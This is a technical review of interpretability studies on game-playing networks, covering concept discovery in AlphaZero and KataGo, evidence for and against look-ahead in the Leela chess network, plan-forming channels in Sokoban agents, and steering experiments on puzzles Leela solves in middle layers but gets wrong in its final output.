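Even a perfect result with the grandmasters wouldn't show that people can learn everything important in AlphaZero. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the machine's unfamiliar concepts into those people could grasp with effort or a good explanation, and "alien concepts", which no explanation can effectively translate into human terms. On this account, interpretability depends on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behaviour. Schut and colleagues can't test this conjecture because they discard any concept their student network fails to learn from examples.

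The filter is a rough guide to what people can learn. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design, so it may easily learn things that people can't. It may also fail to learn from a few positions what a person could understand from one sentence.

For the same reasons, the 97.6% of candidates that it removed can't be used to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is alien. Many of those vectors may represent nothing at all, or fit only the position that produced them. To study the rest, researchers would first need to show by intervention that AlphaZero uses a rejected vector, and then seriously try to teach it to people. If they repeatedly failed to teach a vector that clearly affects strong moves, that would be the best evidence so far for the pessimists.

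*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) interprets the grandmaster study as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable, using "alien" in a weaker sense that includes concepts people can learn. Both claims go somewhat beyond the evidence, because the novelty filter is a weak test of whether a concept is unfamiliar and the grandmasters' improvement may not come from learning the concepts. Still, the best players could at least follow many of AlphaZero's surprising plans after seeing them, which counts against the strongest pessimism.

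### Explaining KataGo's judgements to Go players

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, also tried to explain KataGo's value network by describing the patterns of stones that affect its evaluation. The network estimates White's probability *p* of winning. They measured White's advantage as *v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 in an even position and positive when White is ahead.

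Their method removes stones from the board and measures how *v* changes. The interaction of a set of stones *S* is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

where *v*(*T*) is White's advantage when only the stones in *T* remain from those under study. For example, suppose the advantage is 0 without either of two stones, 0.2 with the first alone, 0.3 with the second alone and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.0, the part of the advantage that exists only when both stones are present. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND interaction. They add OR interactions, which take effect if any stone in the set is present.

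The number of subsets doubles with every stone, so the researchers chose ten stones in each position, five of each colour, and left the others in place. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the board. The sum of all the interactions has to match the network's output on every one of these boards, because the formula only rearranges the same numbers. The finding that over 90% of the interactions had small effects in 50 test positions is more informative.

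This simplicity comes partly from the method. At first, most of the important interactions involved many stones, and Zhou and colleagues traced this to unrealistic boards. KataGo learned from games with about equal numbers of stones on each side, and its output levels off when one side has far more. They corrected for this and also describe an optional penalty on interactions of six or more stones. The patterns became simpler, but some may still reflect KataGo's output on boards that never occur in real games.

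About 100 to 250 interactions remained for each position, which was too many to teach, so Zhou and colleagues looked for smaller groups of stones, called coalitions, that appear in several interactions. A coalition receives a share of each interaction that contains it, in proportion to its size. For example, a three-stone coalition gets 0.6 from a five-stone interaction with an effect of 1.0. With guidance from professional players, the researchers marked 50 coalitions and asked the players to interpret some of the results.

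Several of the patterns made sense to the players. In one position, adding a particular white stone to a group lowered White's score, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other patterns confused them, such as a set of four stones that favoured White by 1.34 but favoured Black by 1.71 when one stone was swapped for another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such cases offer new insight into Go. They may also be side effects of removing stones, and the study has no test to tell these apart. It also didn't measure whether anyone played better after seeing the patterns, so it provides no evidence that players can learn from the explanations.

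As Filan noted, Go players have also learned from programs without looking inside them. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as nodes in a network, and use KataGo to estimate how strongly the nodes in each pair depend on each other. They define "tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these link strengths, so tension grows when many parts of the board depend on each other at once. Two groups joined by a link of 0.5 have a tension of 0.5, while three groups with a 0.5 link between every pair have a tension of 1.

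Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 after AlphaGo's victories, and then settled at a higher level than before. Players since 2016 leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors, which brings them closer to the program Leela Zero. More tension isn't always a sign of skill, since random play has the most tension for much of the game and beginners have more than masters. AlphaGo can't be the only cause of the rise, which started years before it. But the timing of the peak makes it likely that professionals learned something from the new programs.

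People may find it much harder to learn from machines in other fields. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy spreads only if people can easily recognise that it is better. It contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero with DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, whose superhuman predictions have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

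## Evidence for and against look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers can find a concept in a network, or teach it to a grandmaster, without knowing how the network uses its concepts to choose a move. Recovering an algorithm, a series of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, is a harder test of interpretability tools. Chess suits this test because researchers know at least one algorithm to look for, which is look-ahead. People and hand-written engines both work out future moves before they choose the current one.

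Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead in Leela's policy network, without its tree search. They define look-ahead as representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present move. Search also involves comparing different lines of play. In a post about the work, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, fall back on a generally safe move. A network might also manage without look-ahead by using pattern recognition, having learned which moves tend to be good when the pieces stand in certain arrangements.

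### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

Their early results were noisy, probably because Leela could solve many of the puzzles by pattern matching. So they used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters to the main network's 109 million, to filter the puzzles. They discarded every puzzle in which the weaker network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, and kept only those in which the main network gave each of these moves at least 50%. They also required the weaker network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because when the reply is obvious, there is only a single third move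 to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, but the results don't show how often Leela uses look-ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

Activation patching requires an altered version of each puzzle. A program generates a few hundred legal positions per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. It keeps those in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10% while the weaker network's preference for that move hardly drops. It rejects positions that have become much better for the player, because an even stronger move may simply have displaced the original one. From the rest, it picks the position that changes the weaker network's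 output least. The alteration therefore has a large effect on Leela's output and very little on the weaker network's.

### One puzzle, move by move

In the knight puzzle from the explanation of patching, White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6.

1. White moves the knight to g6, where a pawn can capture it.
2. Black takes the knight, which is the only reply. The capture opens the h-file, the column on which Black's king stands.
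3. White moves the rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the open file.

Without the third move, White has simply lost a knight. The altered position differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the king.

Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time. Patching h6 had the largest effect on the knight move in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The effects of h6 and g6 follow from the network's design, since h6 is the only square where the inputs differ and Leela computes the knight move's score partly from the activations on g6. The design doesn't explain the effect of h4, which stands out only because the rook reaches it on the third move.

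### Patching, attention heads and a probe

The same pattern holds on average over all the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

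The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. The result is still odd if Leela plays out the moves in order, because the rook can't give checkmate until the pawn has captured.

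They then patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), had by far the largest average effect. It often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, which in the knight puzzle would be from h4 to g6. Of the 4,096 weights in the head's table, the one for this link is the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles; a drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

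Other heads link squares according to how the pieces move. The researchers found 22 for knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. To test whether Leela uses these heads to compute what happens after the third move, they took puzzles with longer solutions. They blocked information from leaving the square where the third move ends, but only in the heads that match the piece moving there. If a rook was going to h4, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from.

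The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference. The rook hasn't yet moved to h4 in the position that Leela receives, so these results are good evidence that the network computes something about a rook standing there.

The last experiment used a probe to predict where the third move lands. The probe gives each square *y* a probability

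Pr(*y*) ∝ exp(**h**ᵧᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* **h**₁)

where **h**ᵧ is the list of activations on square *y*, **h**₁ is the list for the square where the first move lands, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. An attention head uses the same kind of formula to set how much one square draws on another. After layer 12, the probe found the correct square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

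The random network shows that the probe can't compute the third move by itself. But a strong network without look-ahead would also represent attacked squares, trapped kings and many other features that help predict the move, so a probe on the weaker chess network would be a stricter comparison.

In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Jenner said that the probe result alone would be only suggestive. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but random changes can do about as much harm. The researchers had not shown that adding a direction could make Leela plan a different move. Jenner also said the other interventions had large but inconsistent effects, and none in some of the filtered puzzles.

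All the effects are weaker when the opponent's reply doesn't capture the piece that has just moved. In those puzzles, the one special attention weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 combined, so the head may work mainly on sacrifices. The filter left out every puzzle that Leela gets wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the tests on such puzzles and also finds look-ahead, although the last layers override it.

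### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same retrained copy of Leela. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn.

Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares where the pieces land, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on a new square. Sorting the puzzles this way showed that the importance of the last move's square depended heavily on the type of position.

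| Last three moves | Three-move type | Five-move type | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strongest |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| Player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weakest |

The network seems to use the same mechanisms to look different numbers of moves ahead. In puzzles of type 11223, attention head L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square, just as it does from the third move's square in puzzles of type 112. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has learned general mechanisms instead of separate rules for each turn.

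But the table is also evidence against a fully general procedure, because a program that simply plays out moves would work the same way whether or not two of them land on the same square. Leela also seems to process checkmates separately, since head L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate and another head, L12H17, matters more in the rest.

The evidence that Leela looks ahead to the seventh move is weak. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

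Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. This required puzzles in which Leela splits its probability between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other.

This is evidence that Leela can represent two lines at once, but it doesn't establish that Leela compares them. Move probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. Suppose two moves have 45% each and the remaining moves share 10%. If patching cuts the first move's weight from 45 to 15, the total falls to 70, and the second move's probability rises to 45/70, or 64%, although its weight hasn't changed.

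An informal test that Jenner described on AXRP comes closer to showing search. The researchers set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a checkmate. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but dropped when they interfered with both. This would fit an evaluation that depends on the better of the two lines, but the researchers never turned the test into a systematic experiment. Lin and colleagues also report signs of parallel reasoning in a newer Leela network, which they find consistent with the design of its policy head.

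### The case for multi-move patterns

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), LessWrong user p.b. argues that Leela may only recognise "multi-move patterns". For example, moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. With more training, a network could learn further conditions, such as which squares must be empty.

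This objection is serious because such a pattern would produce much the same experimental results. To apply the pattern, the network has to check whether a rook can use h4 and pass the result to g6. Patching h4 or cutting the link to g6 would then worsen the network's output even if it never plays out the moves.

According to p.b., unusual positions should help show whether a network plays out moves or relies on learned patterns. A procedure for playing out moves works in any position, while a network needs many examples to learn all the conditions of a pattern. So p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from real games and are usually hard to solve by guessing. The German association for chess composition, Schwalbe, has 193,704 such problems on its website. After p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, 54,424 remained,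 all with White to move and win. In 1,895 of these, only one move wins, and 1,274 of those are forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

If Leela finds the right move by working out the checkmate, its value output should also give White a high chance of winning. The results don't fit this:

- Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, and it solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones.
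- For the checkmates that it solved, its estimate of White's winning chances was about 40%, regardless of their length. For those that it missed, the estimate was about 30%.
- When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

A person who finds a forced checkmate stops worrying about material, but Leela's evaluation does not change in this way. On this evidence, p.b. accepts that look-ahead may sometimes contribute to Leela's success, but rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of the explanation.

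The result for longer checkmates is weaker evidence against look-ahead than it seems. Shorter problems probably have more surprising first moves, as p.b. points out. The length of a checkmate problem is also given in full turns, so a mate in *n* takes 2*n* − 1 moves by Jenner's count. A mate in 4 takes seven moves, which is already near the limit that Cruz found, and a mate in 8 takes fifteen, which is further than anyone has claimed Leela looks ahead. Leela's low confidence in short checkmates is harder to reconcile with look-ahead, since a mate in 2 takes only three moves, like the knight puzzle.

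Jenner replied in the comments that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which gets the first move right partly by luck because the move looks natural for other reasons. Filtering with the weaker network was meant to exclude such cases. On the filtered puzzles, Leela's evaluation does respond to future moves. When Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments using Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of its choice of move, they got broadly the same results.

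Jenner also conceded that only a small part of Leela's strength may come from look-ahead, and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. The paper makes the narrower claim that Leela's representations of future moves affect its choice of the present one. Jenner places Leela far from both ends of a spectrum that runs from a table listing an answer for every position to a brute-force search with no chess knowledge.

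In p.b.'s view, this spectrum must have a turning point, where a network that has learned to search no longer needs much of its stored knowledge, and Leela hasn't reached it. Jenner would probably agree that Leela hasn't reached it, and knew of no experiment on which the two would clearly predict different results.

### What the experiments rule out

| Experiment | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
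|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's square | Leela choosing these moves only from features around the first move | Whether the square stores a future move or one condition of a pattern |
| Cutting one weight in L12H12 | The third move's square having no direct influence on the first move's | How the information on the third move's square arises |
| Blocking the piece-movement heads | The square mattering equally for any kind of piece | Whether the heads work out consequences or match familiar arrangements |
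| Probe with a random network | The probe doing all the work | Whether Leela uses what the probe reads |
| Cruz's puzzles with two good moves | Leela representing only one line at a time | Whether it compares the lines |
| Composed problems | Leela reliably recognising forced wins in unusual positions | Short look-ahead in other positions |

Under Jenner and colleagues' definition, a multi-move pattern can count as look-ahead if the network represents the rook's move to h4 and uses it to choose the knight move. Much of the dispute is therefore about how general the process is. No one has shown that the network performs full search, but simple patterns that ignore later moves explain the results on the filtered puzzles poorly.

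As p.b. notes, researchers would need to control the network's training data to measure generality. They could train a network without any positions in which a knight sacrifice opens a file for a rook, then test whether it still finds the idea. Pálsson and Björnsson did something similar when they retrained Stockfish's network without positions containing a particular concept. A network that can play out moves should do much better on the missing idea than one that relies on patterns from its training data.

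Before the project, Jenner had assumed that finding signs of search would go together with understanding how Leela works. Look-ahead turned out to be surprisingly easy to detect, but the algorithm behind it is still mostly unknown. Researchers have located representations of future moves and can say what some of them stand for, but nobody can yet write down the steps Leela uses to compute them.

### Planning in Sokoban

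Researchers have recovered much more of an algorithm from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks, of a type called DRC, learn from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square of the board, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. A second probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows.

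A DRC network repeats its computation several times before each action, so the researchers could watch the routes develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they proved unworkable. The probes' predictions became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent 15 more rounds of computation by making it stand still for five steps.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the activations to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent take the long route itself in 98.8% of levels, and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. By contrast, Jenner and colleagues' interventions on Leela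 made the correct move less likely but didn't produce a chosen alternative.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm from the weights. Their DRC network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected all 96 and found 59 that store the plan. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%.

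The plan develops as follows:

1. The network activates the path channels near boxes and targets, which starts short pieces of route.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, extend each piece one square at a time. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so routes mostly turn when they can't continue.
3. Obstacles add negative values. The same kernels pass these back along the route and delete its last few steps, so that another route can form.
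4. Where short-term plans for different directions compete on a square, the strongest activation suppresses the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the weights. When they set the weights between the two competing channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. They also found the kernels and the competition between routes in four other networks they trained separately.

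The account is still partial, since 21 channels have no clear meaning. The papers also compare DRC agents with other programs rather than with people, so this work doesn't count as recovering a superhuman algorithm.

Changing the agent-movement channels also steered the agent more reliably than using a probe for its movements, making it take a chosen alternative action in 53.2% of trials compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. The probe that predicts Leela's third move could have the same fault, even if it is accurate.

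Sokoban was easier to interpret than chess for several reasons. A push moves a box by one square, and the Sokoban network's kernels connect only nearby squares, so one step of a plan corresponds closely to one use of the weights. The network also applies the same weights repeatedly, so an explanation of one round covers the others. Leela runs once per move, and each of its 15 layers has different weights. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan can be a single route, whereas a chess plan has to allow for the opponent's replies.

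Leela has a component called smolgen, which adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board. Jenner and colleagues could measure the weight that links h4 to g6 without explaining it, but they expect smolgen to make it much harder to work out how the network computes such weights.

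## Tracing whole decisions and finding hidden errors in game-playing networks

The look-ahead experiments located parts of Leela that represent future moves, but they didn't trace a whole decision from the board to the chosen move. Lin and colleagues tried this in BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. BT4 plays better than the people who helped interpret it. Without search, it won all five games against the best of them, who was rated above 2100.

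### Sparse replacements for the network's parts

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a sparse imitation of the attention part of every transformer layer, and another of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately.

They imitated each MLP with a transcoder, which takes the MLP's input **x** and predicts the MLP's output **y**:

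**z** = Top-K(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ), **ŷ** = *W*ₔ**z** + **b**ₔ

Top-K keeps the K largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero. Here each transcoder has 16,384 features and K is 30. The formula is much like that of an SAE, except that a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its own input.

For attention, they used low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). An ordinary attention head moves a whole list of numbers from one square to another, while a Lorsa feature moves only one number. Its strength on square *i* is

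*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (**w** · **x**ⱼ)

where *A*ᵢⱼ is how much square *i* draws on square *j*, and **w** · **x**ⱼ is the number that square *j* supplies. Suppose a feature on h7 draws on d3 with weight 0.9 and on f1 with weight 0.1, and the two squares supply 2.0 and 0.5. The strength on h7 is then 1.8 + 0.05 = 1.85, nearly all of it from d3. If d3 holds a bishop that attacks h7, and the same pattern appears in many other positions, the feature probably tracks which squares a bishop attacks.

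Three chess players, rated above 1000, 2000 and 2100, scored features and ordinary MLP neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistently each one responded to the same kind of thing and how complex that thing was.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players didn't see which squares the Lorsa features drew on, which may have lowered those scores. A more basic limit is that people can only recognise patterns they understand. If a feature tracked an idea that no club player has had, its activations would probably look inconsistent to all three players.

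Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and checked them with a program. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares that activate the feature.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares that an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
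| A check that will cost a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The opposing queen threatens immediate checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules fit simple features very well and tactical ones much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which a threat of checkmate, for example, might activate one of several narrower features depending on the details. This is plausible, but it means that the proposed meaning is too broad, and nobody has yet stated the narrower one. The researchers also chose the 21 features from those they could interpret. BT4's replacements have 491,520 features, and the rule checks can't show how many of the others are interpretable.

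### Building a pathway by steering

To explain a move, Lin and colleagues build a graph of the features that contribute to it, which they call a reasoning pathway:

1. They take each active feature, subtract its contribution from the activations, and record how much the move's probability changes.
2. They keep the features with the largest effects. In their main example, they keep 200.
3. For each pair of these features in different layers, they subtract the earlier one and record how much the strength of the later one changes.
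4. They draw a link if the change is more than 10%, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

With 30 active features on each of 64 squares in 30 parts of the network, a single position has about 57,600 active features. A pathway of 200 includes only a small fraction of them, although it should include those that matter most individually. As with any test for necessity, it may miss features that can substitute for one another.

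Pathways for different moves have few features in common. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves in many positions, and divided the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. The average was 7%, or about 13 shared features. It fell to 1.6% in positions where BT4 strongly favoured one move.

### Why BT4 missed a checkmate in one

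Lin and colleagues' main example is the position where BT4 ranks a pawn capture above immediate checkmate. White's queen can take a pawn on h7 next to Black's king. The king can't take the queen because a bishop on d3 protects it, and Black's rook on f7 can't take it because a black knight on g7 blocks the way.

BT4 uses both facts. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut that link in all three, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares the black rook defends, and is active on g7 but not h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, lowered the probability to 9.3%.

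White's own pawn on g2 kept BT4 from choosing the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%, and leaving it there but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives defence too much weight. They say the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, so the network favours a cautious move and becomes less sensitive to an immediate win.

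The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence about the bishop and the rook. One proposed step runs through a feature for queen exchanges, but strongly suppressing that feature raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. Another runs through a feature for threats by opposing rooks and queens, and changing it lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the checkmate by 62 points, so most of the pawn feature's effect is still unexplained.

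The network's raw scores for the moves suggest a further problem.

| Move | Normal score | Score without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.53 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 |

The score of the checkmate rose by 1.5, while the other two scores fell by 3.1 and 4.2. BT4 therefore chose the checkmate largely because the scores of the alternatives fell. A player who had recognised the checkmate wouldn't care how good the other moves were. The pathway shows which pawn decided the choice, but it doesn't explain why the choice was close when one of the moves was checkmate.

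Such misses are rare. BT4 solves 99.6% of a sample of 20,000 checkmate-in-one puzzles and fails about 80. It solves 70.7% of checkmate-in-five puzzles. Researchers could build pathways for the roughly 80 checkmate-in-one failures to find out whether too much weight on defence is a common cause or specific to one position.

Another example is closer to the problem of understanding a superior player than the checkmate in one, which anyone can verify. White's only good move is a knight sacrifice on e5, and Lin and colleagues say that even their 2100-rated player might miss it. BT4 ranks it first, with a probability of 42.7%. The pathway includes a newly opened file for a rook and a later queen check on f7, which are sensible reasons that a club player can follow. An engine can confirm that the sacrifice works but not that these are all of BT4's reasons.

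### How much the replacements leave out

Lin and colleagues report that each replacement captures more than 60% of the variance in the output of the part it imitates, with an average error below 30% of the output's size. The attention replacements in the middle layers are the least accurate.

These figures describe each part separately. With all 30 replacements in place, slight errors from earlier ones would feed into later ones and could build up. Lin and colleagues report no test of how well BT4 would play with all the replacements in place. Such a test would show whether they are faithful in Gabriel Goh's sense.

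All the steering takes place in the original network, so the computation that the replacements miss still runs and affects the move. A pathway can therefore be accurate for every feature it contains but leave out an important cause. Any ideas in BT4 that people lack could be in that missing computation or among the features that nobody could interpret.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

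*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies a larger set of errors, using the logit lens to get a choice of move from each layer of the older Leela network. The lens needs some adaptation to work on Leela. In most recent language models, each attention part or MLP adds its output to a running total. A researcher can stop at any layer and pass the total to the output head after one final rescaling. Leela rescales the total itself after every addition:

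**h**′ = LayerNorm(α**h** + Attention(**h**))

**h**″ = LayerNorm(α**h**′ + MLP(**h**′))

Here α is a constant, and LayerNorm gives the numbers on each square a standard average and spread, then multiplies each by a learned factor. The policy head couldn't use the numbers without the later rescalings, so Sandmann and colleagues keep those and set only the outputs of the later attention parts and MLPs to zero. Some other versions of the lens train a small translator to match the network's final answer, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the output.

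This lens revealed the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues selected them with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and compared them with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela gives each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played, so it can finish the combination if someone else starts it. Several other Leela networks also have forgotten puzzles.

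The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. About 46% of the solutions end in checkmate. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's own value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move that Leela prefers. An examiner could look for such disagreements between the value output and the chosen move without knowing the right answer, but would first need to know how often they occur when the chosen move is correct.

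Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles, and it seems to work normally. Patching the square of the third move has the usual large effect, and a probe can predict that square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. They also took the puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, and cut the single link in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore produced the solution in at least some of the forgotten puzzles, while in others, other computations in the network may also have favored the move.

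The reversal happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention sublayer, so the final MLP must displace it.

The training objective doesn't cause this forgetting. Leela's policy is trained to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on each forgotten puzzle, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the solution.

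### A late preference for safe play

To find out what changes between the layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which of Stockfish 8's concepts each layer favours. For a concept *c*, a position *s* and the position *s*ₘ after move *m*, a layer's preference is

Δ*c* = Σₘ π(*m*) [*c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*)]

where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that lowers the safety of its own king by 20 points and 40% to one that raises it by 10. Its preference is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8, so on average it is choosing to expose its king.

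Early and middle layers favour making threats and exposing the opposing king. The last few layers shift towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this shift causes Leela to forget puzzles, and tested the idea by steering. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for a given concept, then pushed the activations along or against it.

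The best setting changed the activations one layer before the end, making Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles and then applied it to the forgotten ones.

| Puzzles | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| General set, all puzzles | Solve rate rises from 88.6% to 92.5% |
| General set, unsolved before | 519 newly solved |
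| General set, solved before | 129 lost |
| General set, never solved by any layer | 34.4% newly solved |
| Separate collection of forgotten puzzles | 71.7% recovered |

Steering Leela against safety made it fail about 1.5% of the puzzles it had already solved, but it gained four puzzles for each one it lost. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. Steering in random directions helped much less. Steering against safety also worked better than one would expect if the concepts only represented checks, captures and sacrifices.

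Steering also let the network solve a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover hidden solutions. It probably makes the network more likely to play aggressive moves in general. That helps in puzzles, where a sacrifice is often correct. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, so steering could easily do harm there, and the puzzle results don't show that the steered network is a better player.

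Removing Leela's last layer isn't a good remedy. The layer adds about 600 rating points, and without it Leela would miss 23.3% of the puzzles it now solves. It also shifts Leela toward more cautious moves, which is usually right, but Sandmann and colleagues haven't yet traced how the final MLP computes this shift.

The important result for interpretability is that a correctly identified algorithm may not determine the network's output. Someone who found look-ahead in one of these positions and read off the winning line would confidently predict the wrong move. To predict the move reliably, they would also need to know what else influences the choice and which influence is strongest. The missed checkmate described by Lin and colleagues is a similar case in a different network, BT4, which represents the facts that make the checkmate work but gives other considerations more weight.

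### Beating superhuman Go programs

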